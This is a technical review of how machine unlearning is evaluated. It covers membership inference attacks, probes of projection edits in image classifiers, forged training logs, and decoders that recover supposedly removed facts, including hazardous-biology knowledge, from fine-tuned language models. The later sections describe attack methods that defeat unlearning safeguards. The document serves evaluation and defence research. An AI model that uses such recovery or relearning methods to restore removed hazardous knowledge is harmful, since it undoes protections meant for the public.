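In the theorem, a direction v of length one is ε-insensitive if moving R one step along v changes every score by nearly the same amount, with all the changes within ε of a common value. (This ε is unrelated to the one in approximate unlearning.) For example, with a three-word vocabulary, changes of 5.01, 4.99 and 5.00 give ε = 0.01.

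Let S be the sensitive concept, such as the correct answer to a question, and let μ_S be the average position along v of representations with that value of the concept. Let Z be the word the model outputs. The theorem gives two bounds on mutual information:

- At the output: I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S).
- In the hidden state: I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²).

Here τ² is the variance of the noise along v, and N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance when μ_S is normally distributed. If μ_S is normal with variance 1, τ² is 0.25 and ε is 0.01, then the output carries at most 0.0001 nats of information about the concept (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the hidden state carries at least 0.8 nats. An editor can reduce the first bound to zero by changing only W, which leaves the second bound unchanged.

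The theorem assumes that the noise along v follows a bell curve, and that this noise and everything perpendicular to v are independent of both the context and the concept. An ordinary network does not satisfy these assumptions because it computes R from C without any randomness, so no noise is left once we know the context and the concept.

The output bound also has a problem, because in a network like this, the model's output word adds no information about the correct answer once we know the context. I(S; Z | C) is therefore zero even for an unedited model that answers every question correctly. The hidden-state bound is vacuous for a yes-or-no concept, because a quantity with only two possible values has an entropy power of zero.

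Fortunately, the main point does not need these assumptions. If a step along v changes all the scores by exactly the same amount, then

softmax(W(R + tv) + b) = softmax(WR + b)

for every number t. No test of the outputs, whether for membership or for the concept, can detect where R lies along v. A probe on R can. If automobiles lie around 1 along v and everything else lies around −1, with bell curves of standard deviation 0.5, a probe that checks the sign is right 97.7% of the time. This holds for image classifiers as well as language models.

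A case where the attack fails but the concept remains is easy to build. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and froze everything except its last layer. They set the forget class's score to minus infinity in the original model's output and trained the last layer to reproduce the resulting probabilities. They called this head distillation and compared it with five published unlearning methods.

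All six methods brought accuracy on the forget class to zero. Head distillation came closest to the retrained model on the membership attack and second closest in output probabilities. It took 6.2 seconds, and the others took about 30 to 60 times as long.

The representation entering the last layer was unchanged for every picture, so any probe that could find the forget class in the original network would find it just as well in the edited one. An edit that removed nothing from the representations therefore got the best score on the membership attack, and a larger sample or better-calibrated threshold would not have changed that. This is the clearest counterexample to the argument that a failed attack shows the concept is gone, because we know by construction what the edit left in place. Reisizadeh and colleagues' probes of edited language models, covered in a later section, suggest that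 published methods often leave a lot in place too.

### When a failure counts as evidence

Many failed attacks are also too small to mean much. When an attack is close to guessing, the standard error of its AUC with m members and n non-members is about

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

| Members and non-members (each) | Standard error | True AUCs compatible with a measured 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.39–0.61 |
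| 100 | 0.041 | 0.42–0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.47–0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.49–0.51 |

With 100 members and 100 non-members, an attack whose true AUC is 0.58 would give a statistically significant result only about half the time. LiRA's AUC on the largest language model in the experiments described earlier was below 0.58.

Small samples are even worse at finding rare exposures. If the model has memorised one training example in a hundred and responds to the rest as it does to unseen examples, a random sample of 100 members will contain no memorised example 37% of the time. A sample of 100 non-members is also too small to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because a single false positive gives a rate of 1%.

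The number of models matters as well as the number of examples. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried an older kind of audit that distinguishes between two unlearned models. With ten runs, the audit gave a lower bound of zero even when it made no mistakes, because the confidence intervals for its error rates were wide. For example, an attack that is right only 74% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of getting ten in a row right.

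None of this means that a failed attack is never evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the edit removed what it was meant to remove, and the attack fails 95% of the time after true removal (the other 5% are false alarms). How far a failure should raise our estimate depends on how often the attack would also fail if the removal had not worked. If that is 60%, the new probability is

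(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 61%.

If the attack would fail only 5% of the time without removal, the same calculation gives 95%.

| How often the attack fails without removal | New probability, starting from 50% | New probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 61% | 28% |
| 20% | 83% | 54% |
| 5% | 95% | 83% |

In the first row, the attack fails equally often whether or not the concept is gone, so a failure is not evidence either way. Mandal and Gottwald's attacks on their image generators were close to this case.

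Papers seldom report the failure rate without removal, which depends on how the edit falls short as well as on the attack. U-LiRA might rarely miss an edit that leaves the output probabilities slightly wrong. But an attack on the outputs might fail nearly as often against head distillation as against true removal, since the outputs look almost like those of a retrained model. For a reader who thinks such an edit is a serious possibility, a row near the top of the table is the right one, however many examples the attack used.

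Running more attacks helps only if they could succeed in different circumstances. If ten attacks each failed 60% of the time when the concept had not been removed, and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together only 0.6% of the time, so ten failures would be strong evidence of removal. But ten attacks that all use the model's confidence on the same pictures will tend to fail together, so their ten failures may be little more evidence than one.

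### The argument for measuring proportions instead

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, also conclude that a failed membership attack does not imply forgetting, but for a different reason. The usual attacker trains a classifier to separate members from non-members, then applies it to examples the model was supposed to forget. These examples may resemble neither group, but the classifier has to assign them to one, and if it labels them non-members, the auditor counts them as forgotten.

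This is a real weakness of population attacks, and it is the reason U-LiRA uses shadow models that have undergone unlearning. Sun and colleagues go further and say they prove that the resulting bias is unavoidable. Their proof starts from a standard result in learning theory that limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. They then add a term for the mismatch between the attacker's training examples and the forgotten ones:

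error on forgotten examples ≤ training error + statistical error + √(D/2).

D is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two densities, with the attacker's training examples on top.

The inequality is an upper bound on the attacker's error, so it allows the error to grow with the mismatch but does not show that it does. An attacker could be right about every forgotten example even when D is huge. A difference in the densities by a factor of about 7.4 anywhere is also enough to make the bound useless, because the last term then reaches 1 and no error rate can exceed 1.

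The proof also assumes the mismatch. Sun and colleagues motivate this assumption by saying that members push the model's weights one way during training, non-members do not push them at all, and unlearned examples push them the other way. That account fits gradient ascent but not projection or retraining. Projection involves no such training, and after retraining, randomly chosen forgotten examples are non-members. Their conclusion is right, but head distillation supports it much better than this inequality does.

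Their replacement, Statistical Membership Inference (SMI), treats the forgotten examples' features as a blend of member and non-member features, and estimates the share ρ that comes from non-members instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict on each example. If some feature averages 10 for members, 4 for non-members and 5.2 for forgotten examples, the best-fitting share is (10 − 5.2)/(10 − 4) = 80%. One version of SMI matches the covariances of the features. The more accurate version, SMI-M, matches the averages of a large family of nonlinear functions of the features. Neither needs shadow models, so the audit takes seconds, whereas training a single shadow model takes about 40 minutes.

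Sun and colleagues tested SMI-M on retrained models, for which the correct answer is 100%. It gave about 90% to 94%, usually closer to 100% than the membership attacks they compared it with. It also separated retraining from approximate methods:

| Method | SMI-M's estimate of the forgotten share |
|---|---|
| Retraining | 90–94% |
| SCRUB | 62–78% |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 55–69% |
| Fisher (a method that adds noise to weights) | 33–45% |

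This is useful as a comparison, but the numbers depend on settings such as the width of SMI-M's kernel, which determines how close two examples must be to count as similar. On one set of retrained models, cutting the width to a quarter of the usual value changed the estimate from 90% to 24%. The method also needs about 20 examples per class, and its assumption of a blend can fail. When the researchers faked unlearning with adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to mislead a network), the estimated share was far above 10, when it should never exceed 1. They point out that an auditor can at least tell from such a value that something is wrong.

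SMI still measures membership. An estimate of 100% for cats would mean that the model treats the cats it was trained on like cats it has never seen, but the model might still be able to distinguish both groups from dogs.

### A record that is safe today

The result of an attack on one record also depends on the rest of the training data. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used LiRA to find the 5,000 images whose membership was easiest to infer. They removed those images, trained new models on the rest, and attacked again.

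At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack originally found 1.5% of members. If the remaining images had stayed as hard to attack as before, that share would have fallen to 0.1%. It fell only to 0.6%, because some images that had been safe became exposed. Removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. Carlini and colleagues compare the effect to peeling an onion, because removing the most unusual examples exposes the next most unusual ones.

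The effect is mostly local. Removing 25 well-chosen training images for each of ten images on which the attack's advantage had been below 0.02 raised the average advantage from 0.02 to 0.14. Near-duplicates make each other especially hard for the attack to detect. For the five images most affected, removing one or two duplicates raised the advantage by 42 percentage points on average.

The duplicates show that an attack can fail on an image even when the model has learned what the image contains. The attack did poorly on these images because the model had learned the same thing from their copies and so behaved much the same whether or not a given image was in the training set. Similarly, an attack on a single automobile photograph may fail because the model trained on thousands of similar ones.

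An auditor who uses an attack to check unlearning might find that it fails on a record and conclude that the model has no trace of that record. But if other people then have their data deleted and the company retrains the model, the same attack could succeed. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker could cause this deliberately by requesting the deletion of records that protect someone else's record from the attack. The effect concerns new models trained on changed data, so it does not undermine a result about a model that nobody will update, but a result about one version does not carry over to the next.

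### Deletion requests

A defender of membership inference could reply that most of this section is about the wrong goal, and that membership is the right variable when a person asks a company to delete their photographs. That person wants the company's model to be as it would have been without the photographs, and wants nobody to be able to tell that it trained on them. They do not want the model to stop recognising faces.

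I think this reply is correct about individual records, and it fully answers the objection that membership and concepts are different things. It does not answer the objections about lower bounds and small samples. A weak attack can miss a person's record as easily as anything else. Fu and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that someone who can query the model both before and after unlearning can infer whether any original training record was a member. The failure of an attack on the new model alone therefore does not show that a person is protected from someone who kept access to the old one.

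Certified unlearning is a better basis for a deletion claim because it comes with a proof that the algorithm meets a version of the (ε, δ) definition for every possible forget set. The guarantee covers the whole edited model, so it limits every attack on that model, including probes and further training. When ε and δ are small, it gives an upper bound on how well any such attack can do, which a failed attack does not provide.

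However, the proof has to apply to the model in question. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited one algorithm whose proof requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. They found that its ε on a CIFAR-100 network was at least 142.5, the largest lower bound among the methods they compared. Attacks are good for showing, as this one did, that a guarantee does not hold.

Even a successful attack may not settle a dispute with an outsider. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, showed how a company could deny a correct accusation that it trained on a particular record. The company forges a training log by replacing the batch used at each step with another that omits the record and changes the weights in nearly the same way. Anyone who checks the log will find that its steps reproduce the model within a small tolerance.

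Kong and colleagues could forge valid logs for at least 98.8% of the training examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. They could not forge them for outliers, whose effect on the weights no other batch reproduces. They say their results do not apply to audits that a company runs on its own models, where nobody is trying to deny anything.

The reply about deletion also does not apply to claims about concepts. A company that deletes every automobile photograph and retrains from scratch has fully met the deletion request, but its new network may still represent automobiles through features it learned from trucks.

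## What stronger attacks recover from image classifiers edited by projection

A network retrained without automobiles classifies most automobile images as trucks. An edited network may not do this, even if it never predicts "automobile" and passes a simple membership attack. The SVD edit that Kodge and colleagues proposed has this problem. POUR-P, the exact projection, also leaves traces inside the network that a probe can detect.

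### The SVD edit's high score

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the SVD edit scored 95.5% on the simple confidence attack, close to the retrained reference's 100%. But that score is an average over ten choices of forget class, with a standard deviation of 14.23. Because no score can exceed 100%, this mean and standard deviation are possible only if nine classes scored about 100% and the tenth about 55%. For the tenth class, the simple attack still recognised nearly half of the training images.

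*Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) repeats the SVD edit on the same dataset and architecture. It reports 0% accuracy on the forget class and 97.2% on the simple attack, so the original result mostly replicates.

The attack's results were less consistent. SCRUB scored 0% in Kodge and colleagues' test but 85.0% when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues ran the same kind of attack. The two groups trained and tuned their models differently, which may explain the gap, but a score that can vary this much is weak evidence for any method.

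### Where the automobiles go

The class membership-inference attack (CMIA) tests whether an edited network treats the forget class as a retrained one would. For automobiles, it works as follows:

1. Train a few networks without automobiles. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used three.
2. Pick a remaining class, such as "truck". Record a retrained network's raw truck score on test images of trucks and of the other eight remaining classes, and train a small classifier to separate the two groups using this one number.
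3. Run the small classifier on test images of automobiles and record the share it accepts as trucks.
4. Repeat for every remaining class and every retrained network. The class with the highest average share is the nearest neighbour. For automobiles it is "truck", with 90.1%.
5. Train a new small classifier on the edited network's own truck scores, and record the share of automobiles it accepts.

For the SVD edit, this share was 52.2%. For example, if trucks typically got a truck score of 12 and the other remaining classes got 0, the small classifier would set its threshold at 6. Most automobiles would score above that threshold in a retrained network, at perhaps 9, but about half of them fall below it in the edited network.

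The scores varied by only 1 to 4 points between runs, so someone given one of the two networks could tell which it was by checking whether the share was above 70%. The attack does not test whether a particular photograph was in the training data, and all the automobile images it uses come from the test set.

Averaged over all ten classes, the SVD edit scored 67.2% and the retrained networks 95.3%. Kodge and colleagues had observed in confusion matrices that their edited network classifies many cats as dogs, as retrained networks do. The CMIA results support that observation but show that the edit falls well short of matching retraining.

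An attacker doesn't need the original training data for this. In another experiment, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained the original network on half of CIFAR-10 and gave the attacker the other half. The attacker used that half, excluding automobiles, to train a single network. The SVD edit then scored 47.9%, compared with 83.1% for the retrained network.

A low CMIA score proves that the edited network differs from a retrained one, but not that it still holds information about automobiles. For example, an edit could destroy every automobile feature and leave the network classifying automobiles as ships.

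A matching score does not prove removal either. In the ideal geometry of neural collapse, the ten class directions have length one and pairwise dot products of −1/9. If an edit deletes the "automobile" output and adds its weights to those of the "truck" output, automobiles and trucks both get a truck score of 1 − 1/9 = 8/9. The small classifier would then accept automobiles about as often as trucks, even though every representation in the network is unchanged.

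Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose an unlearning method, tilted reweighting (TREW), that targets this behaviour. It takes the original network's output probabilities on forget-class images, sets the forget class's probability to zero, and multiplies the probability of each remaining class y by exp(β·s), where s measures how similar y is to the forget class. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 and fine-tunes the network to produce them.

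| β (for automobiles) | Simple attack | CMIA | Accuracy on retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 47.2% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 82.1% | 94.3% |
| 15 | 97.5% | 87.8% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 98.7% | 98.6% | 77.7% |
| Retrained reference | 100% | 90.1% | 94.6% |

With β = 0, the target is the same as in head distillation, the edit from the previous section that changed only the last layer. CMIA detects the mismatch that the simple attack misses. The aim is to match 90.1%, so 98.6% is a worse result than 87.8%, although the paper marks higher CMIA scores as better.

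### Do simple attacks at least rank methods correctly?

Kodge and colleagues also tested their edit with a class-level version of U-LiRA and report that it beat the best competing method by 1.8%. They describe this experiment as using CIFAR-100 in the text, but CIFAR-10 in the caption of the results figure.

On CIFAR-10, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured a U-LiRA accuracy of 79.3% for the SVD edit, where 50% is ideal. Two older methods came closer to 50%. The test used only three pairs of shadow models, so the figures are rough.

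Their scores also allow a check, for class forgetting, of the defence of simple attacks in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, that they usually rank methods as U-LiRA does:

| Method | Simple attack | CMIA | U-LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% | 95.3% | 50% |
| SVD edit | 97.2% | 67.2% | 79.3% |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 96.5% | 84.8% | 72.6% |
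| SCRUB | 85.0% | 10.2% | 71.9% |
| SalUn (edits only the weights most relevant to the forget class) | 96.3% | 9.6% | 97.5% |
| l1-sparse (pushes many weights toward zero) | 100% | 14.2% | 98.3% |

The method l1-sparse gets a perfect score under the simple attack but ranks last of the ten older methods tested under U-LiRA. SCRUB moves from last to first. Across all ten, the rank correlation between the two attacks is −0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Adding the two versions of TREW brings the correlation to about zero.

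Most methods scored between 94% and 98% on the simple attack, so their order within that range is mostly noise. But the reversals of SCRUB and l1-sparse are too large to dismiss as noise.

The defence relies on experiments in which models forgot only some images of a class, and the ranking may well be reliable there. When a model forgets a whole class, a simple attack can even fail to rank an improved version of a method above the original. Raising β in TREW from 0 to 10 made the simple attack's score slightly worse but brought the CMIA score much closer to that of a retrained model.

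U-LiRA and CMIA don't agree closely with each other either. Their rank correlation over the same ten methods is only 0.26, mainly because SCRUB ranks first on U-LiRA and second to last on CMIA. Class-level U-LiRA uses the network's confidence in the forget class, while CMIA uses its score for the nearest remaining class, so an edit can match retraining on one measure but not the other.

### Heat maps that are blank by construction

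Papers on both edits also support their claims with Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of a picture that most affect a chosen class's score. When Kodge and colleagues applied it to their edited network, it no longer highlighted cats, and they concluded that the network retained no features that distinguish the class. After Le and colleagues used POUR-P to remove the fatty tissue class from a classifier of microscope images, the heat map for that class went blank. They took this to mean that the unlearning had reached the network's pretrained backbone.

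For POUR-P, the blank Grad-CAM map follows from the algebra of the edit. The edit projects out the direction of the forget class's output weights w, so the class's score no longer depends on the image. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of that score, which is now zero everywhere. The map would be blank for any backbone, and POUR-P left this one unchanged.

Accuracy on the forget class is just as uninformative here. In the ideal geometry, the output weights of the nine other classes sum to zero after the projection, so their scores for any picture do too. Unless all nine scores are exactly zero, at least one is positive and exceeds the forget class's fixed score of zero, so the network never predicts the forget class, whatever its representations contain.

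The argument applies less exactly to the SVD edit, which changes every layer and only shrinks directions. But the heat maps for this edit are also based on the score of the suppressed class, so they show how the network uses its features for that one output.

### Probing the projected layer

Yong and colleagues used a probe to test each edited network's last representation directly. They froze the network and trained a new linear layer on that representation to predict all ten original CIFAR-10 classes, including the forget class, "airplane".

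| Network | Accuracy on the forget class | New probe's accuracy on the forget class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% |

The retrained network's training data for this task contained no airplanes, yet the probe correctly classifies almost half of airplane images from its features. The probe's accuracy on airplanes is 38 points higher for POUR-P.

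Yong and colleagues almost certainly probed the representation after the projection. POUR-P leaves the encoder (the part of the network before the projection) unchanged, so a probe on the encoder's output should have scored about 98.2%, as it did for the original network. The actual score was 15 points lower. Their similarity scores for POUR-P also differ from the original network's, which could not happen at an unchanged layer.

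So the projection failed to hide the class even at the one place where it acts. This is consistent with POUR's theorem, which guarantees only that the existing classifier will guess. In the ideal limit, a new ten-way probe would make no mistakes, as in the three-class example on the circle. Real classes spread around their means, which may explain why the probe found only 83% of the airplanes.

The probe was also modest, a single linear layer trained for ten passes at a low learning rate. A longer search or a nonlinear probe might recover more from every network in the table, including the retrained one. Yong and colleagues scored the probe on forget-class images it had trained on, but a layer with about 5,000 weights has little capacity to memorise 50,000 images.

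Le and colleagues had tested the representations by training a linear model to tell the forget class's training images from its test images. On CIFAR-10, the model was right 56.7% of the time both before and after POUR-P. The score could hardly have changed, because the encoder had not changed. A membership test also could not have shown whether the network still told airplanes from birds.

On the microscope images, the same test scored 50.4% against test images from the original source and 84.2% against images from a different one. Le and colleagues note that the two sets differ in how the slides were acquired. The high score probably reflects that difference, because a real membership signal should have appeared in both comparisons.

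### A membership score that is too low

Yong and colleagues also ran a membership attack on the outputs. It scored 81.1% on the original network, 26.3% on a retrained one and 10.8% on POUR-P. They mark lower scores as better, which would make POUR-P more successful than retraining. Kodge and colleagues give a better rule, which is that an edited model should match the retrained model's score.

Suppose the score is the share of forget-class images that the attack labels as training members. A retrained network was not trained on airplanes, but it classifies some of them as birds or ships with high confidence, and the attack can therefore label them as members. POUR-P pushes airplanes toward the centre, where the network spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes, so its predictions look less like those for training members than the retrained network's do. Its low score is a side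 effect of meeting the theorem's definition of complete forgetting.

An auditor could use the gap to detect the edit. Out of 100 airplane pictures, the attack would flag about 26 with a retrained network and about 11 with one edited by POUR-P. An auditor who judged a network to be edited when the attack flagged 18 or fewer would be right about 98% of the time. This assumes that retrained networks all have similar scores, but Yong and colleagues give the score of only one retrained network.

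Two other methods scored below 5%, further from the 26.3% reference than POUR-P. The two that came closest to the reference had damaged the network. One still recognised 13.6% of the forget class and had lost 14 points of accuracy on the retained classes, and the other had only 27.6% accuracy left on the retained classes. A score close to the reference is therefore not enough to show that a method worked.

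### How far the representations moved

Probes measure whether one label can be read from a representation. To compare whole representations, Yong and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, CKA tabulates how similar the representations of every pair of images are, then measures how closely two networks' tables match. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Rotating a representation or changing its overall scale doesn't affect the score, which is useful because two training runs can learn the same geometry in different orientations.

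| Network | Forget-class similarity to retrained networks | Retained-class similarity to retrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Another retrained network | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Original | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 0.915 |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 0.891 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 |

On the forget class, POUR-P moved the original network only about a fifth of the way toward the retrained ones. Its score was far below the 0.777 to 0.836 range for pairs of retrained networks, so ordinary variation between training runs does not explain the gap.

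On the retained classes, POUR-P was at the edge of the normal range, and the audit was inconclusive about whether it differed from retraining. This is consistent with the part of POUR's theorem about the retained classes. But the original network scored just as well, so we can credit the projection only with not disturbing those classes.

The mismatch on the forget class varied by direction. Yong and colleagues found the direction in which retraining moves the average airplane representation, and compared the networks along it and perpendicular to it. For both versions of POUR, the similarity was unusually low along that direction and unusually high perpendicular to it, with most of the original airplane geometry still in place.

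SCRUB's probe score was within a point of the retrained reference's, but its representations were less similar to the reference's than the original network's were. A probe can therefore recover no more from an edited network than from a retrained one, even when the two networks differ in other ways.

Le and colleagues' own similarity measurements lead to the same conclusion, although their summary score can hide it. The score combines how well a method preserves the retained classes with how well it forgets. One version counts any departure from the original network as forgetting, and on CIFAR-10 it gave POUR-D 0.85 and the retrained network 0.84. The other version measures similarity to the retrained network, with 1 being a perfect match. It gave POUR-D 0.47, barely above the original network's 0.42. The first version is easier to compute because it needs no retraining, but it credits a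 network for any change, even one that doesn't bring it closer to the retrained network.

The two groups also disagree about what their plots show. Both used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. Le and colleagues say that the structure after POUR mostly resembles the retrained network's. Yong and colleagues see a separate airplane cluster that looks more like the original network's. The probe result supports Yong and colleagues' reading, but t-SNE distorts distances, so a plot alone cannot settle the question.

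### Relearning a class from five pictures

If an edit leaves most of a class's structure in place, the network may need little training to recognise the class again. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned each network on five forget-class images and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on unseen images of that class.

| Network | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on retained classes at that point |
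|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD (weakens the weights most important to the forget class) | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |

POUR-D recovered about three times as fast as the retrained networks and kept more of its accuracy on other classes. SCRUB's speed means little, because its accuracy on the retained classes was zero. This suggests that it was answering "airplane" for nearly every image, which is an easy way to reach 90% accuracy on airplanes.

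POUR-D may recover the forget class faster than a retrained network partly because of its last layer. The method retrains the encoder but keeps the old output weights, including those for the forget class. Relearning only has to move the airplane features back toward the direction that those weights already respond to, while a retrained network has to learn the output weights for that class from scratch. The faster recovery is still a trace of the training data, since the old output weights were learned from it, but it does not prove that the encoder kept the class. Resetting those weights before fine-tuning would separate the two explanations.

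Yong and colleagues do not list POUR-P in this comparison. Someone who can modify a POUR-P network can restore the original by deleting the projection step, so they have little need to fine-tune it.

### A projection designed to withstand probes

In *ESC*, Lee, Park and colleagues measured how much several unlearning methods changed each part of a small image classifier, and found that the output layer accounted for most of the change in every case. They attribute this to the fact that most methods train on a loss computed from the outputs, and changing the last layer is the easiest way to optimize it.

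Erasing Space Concept (ESC) needs only images of the forget class. It collects the model's final representations of these images, applies SVD, and projects out the leading p per cent of the directions. With 512 dimensions and p = 2, it would delete ten directions, whereas POUR-P deletes one.

Deleting more directions makes it harder to spare the retained classes. In the original network, the representations of any two classes had a cosine similarity above 0.5, so they shared a large common part. ESC does not subtract the overall mean before the SVD, so its first direction probably points largely along that common part. A second version, ESC-T, therefore learns which individual entries of the directions to delete. It trains a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 until the network stops classifying the forget images correctly, then rounds each number to 0 or 1. This gives finer control, but the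 masked directions are generally no longer perpendicular, so the edit is no longer an orthogonal projection.

Lee and colleagues score the results by training a new linear layer on the edited representations and dividing its accuracy on the forget class by the original network's accuracy. They report that, by this measure, existing methods retained much of the class and both versions of ESC effectively eliminated it.

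A linear probe is a better test than accuracy or a membership attack, because a method cannot pass it by changing the old output layer. The result still depends on whether the probe has offsets. If an edit sends the forget class exactly to zero, a linear probe without offsets gives every class a score of zero on those images and cannot single them out. A probe with offsets can give the forget class a small constant score and recognise it, provided the other classes stay distinct and at a similar distance from zero. Anyone who claims that a class is linearly unreadable should therefore state whether the probe had offsets.

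ESC also has a different target from POUR. Lee and colleagues argue that a person who asks for their knowledge to be removed will not be satisfied if the network can still infer it from what remains. They accept the retrained reference as the standard for membership attacks but not for knowledge. In Yong and colleagues' results, a probe finds 45% of airplanes in a retrained network. An edit that reduced this to zero would hide the class better than retraining does, but an auditor could tell from the missing 45% that somebody had edited the network.

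Like POUR-P, ESC leaves the encoder frozen, so a probe can still read the class from the representation just before the projection.

### Comparing the weights before and after

Someone who has both the original and the edited weights can often work out what an edit removed. The simplest case is an exact projection folded into the last layer. With the earlier direction v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection changes "truck" output weights of (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). Subtracting the edited weights from the original ones gives (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 times v, so dividing this difference by its length gives v. The weights of every other output also change by a multiple of v.

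In the SVD edit, each layer's weights θ become θ(I − P)ᵀ, where P is the matrix that Kodge and colleagues built to isolate the forget class. Subtracting the new weights from the old gives θPᵀ. If the original weights map no nonzero input to zero, which requires at least as many outputs as inputs, this difference determines P exactly. Otherwise it determines only the part of P that the layer passes on, which is at most ten directions for the last layer of a ten-class network.

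An attacker who has the original network learns little about automobiles from the comparison, since that network already recognises them. But the comparison also reveals which class was removed, and that may be sensitive in itself. In a face-recognition model with one class per person, it could reveal who had asked for deletion. The attacker could run photographs of each person through the original network and see whose representations lie furthest along the recovered directions.

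The comparison is more useful to an auditor, who can calculate how much of each direction survived. For the SVD edit, this would show that the strongest forget-class directions had shrunk but not disappeared. It would also show which layers the edit changed most. Kodge and colleagues found larger weight changes in the later layers of a VGG11 network.

Small changes in early layers are not a fault in themselves. Yong and colleagues compared networks at four depths, and at the first three even the original network had a similarity of about 0.9 to a retrained one. Retraining without a class seems to change those layers little, because they mostly compute features that many classes share.

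With POUR-P, an attacker may not need the original weights to identify the forget class. Folding the projection into the last layer sets that class's output weights to zero, and a row of zeros is easy to find.

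## What can be recovered from edited language models and image generators

Researchers test edits to language models and image generators by trying to make the models produce the removed content again, such as text about an author or pictures of cats. Most of the evidence concerns edits made by fine-tuning rather than by projection.

### Decoding facts from hidden layers

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a replacement output layer, or decoder, at each depth of an edited model to answer questions from the representations at that depth. They started each decoder as a copy of the model's output layer, trained it on 80% of the forget-set questions while keeping the rest of the model frozen, and scored it on the other 20%.

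The researchers used three benchmarks. TOFU is about invented authors, and they took a forget set of 400 questions about 20 of them. MUSE-News tests whether a model can continue news articles word for word and answer questions about the news. WMDP-Bio covers hazardous biology, and the researchers turned its multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones.

The unlearning methods they tested all fine-tune the model, and none of them is a projection. NPO, for example, makes the forget-set answers less likely than they were under the original model, and RMU pushes the hidden representations of forget-set text toward random vectors.

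On MUSE-News, three of the edited models reproduced almost none of the articles' wording, but decoders at several layers still recovered much of it. The correct answer to one question, about the year of a party mentioned in the news, was 2005. Three edited models gave 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a decoder a few layers before the output gave 2005 for all three.

The decoder also recovered knowledge that earlier linear probes, which chose among four answers, had missed. RMU had done well against those probes and had looked like the best method on WMDP-Bio's original questions, where accuracy was 31.2% after RMU, against 41.6% and 42.5% after two other methods (chance is 25%). But the new decoders recovered substantially more knowledge after RMU than after the other methods. A model can fail a multiple-choice test just because the ranking of a few options is scrambled at one position in the text,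 and its representations may still let a decoder write out the answer word by word. The new decoder is also linear at each step, so its advantage comes from what it has to produce and what it trains on.

There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, a decoder can learn a lot from the forget-set answers it trains on. Each decoder for the 7-billion-parameter model used with MUSE-News has about 131 million weights. TOFU has 20 questions per author, and answers about an author's birthplace may help with a held-out question about nationality. Second, the results include no retrained reference, so we cannot tell how much a decoder would get right on a model that had never seen the facts.

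### Training a model against the decoder

Reisizadeh and colleagues then used the decoders to build an unlearning method, PARS. It trains decoders at four layers to recover the forget-set text and updates the model so that the decoders fail. Other terms in the objective suppress the forget-set answers at the output and preserve performance on the retained data.

Min-K%++ estimates whether a model trained on a text. For each word, it calculates how many standard deviations the log-probability is above or below the average for all the words the model could have chosen there, then averages the lowest 40% of these values. A high score suggests that the model trained on the text. On TOFU, PARS scored −104.6, compared with −3.1 to −6.3 for four other unlearning methods and −1.8 for the original model.

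The paper counts lower scores as better, but a score this extreme is probably a fault. The model assigns the forgotten text an extremely low probability, and there is no reason for a model never trained on the text to do so. An attacker could probably identify the forgotten text easily by looking for unusually low scores.

The other TOFU results were much less dramatic. The share of answers that implied the correct one fell from 26.7% to 13.0%, which the paper calls perfect forgetting. With 64 answers sampled per question, the leakage score fell only from 84.3 to 73.7. PARS and NPO both scored 20.4% after brief fine-tuning on some of the forget set.

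PARS held up better on MUSE-News. The comparison includes SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning, and GradDiff, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retained data.

| Model | Verbatim score after edit | Verbatim score after relearning | Question score after edit | Question score after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
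| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

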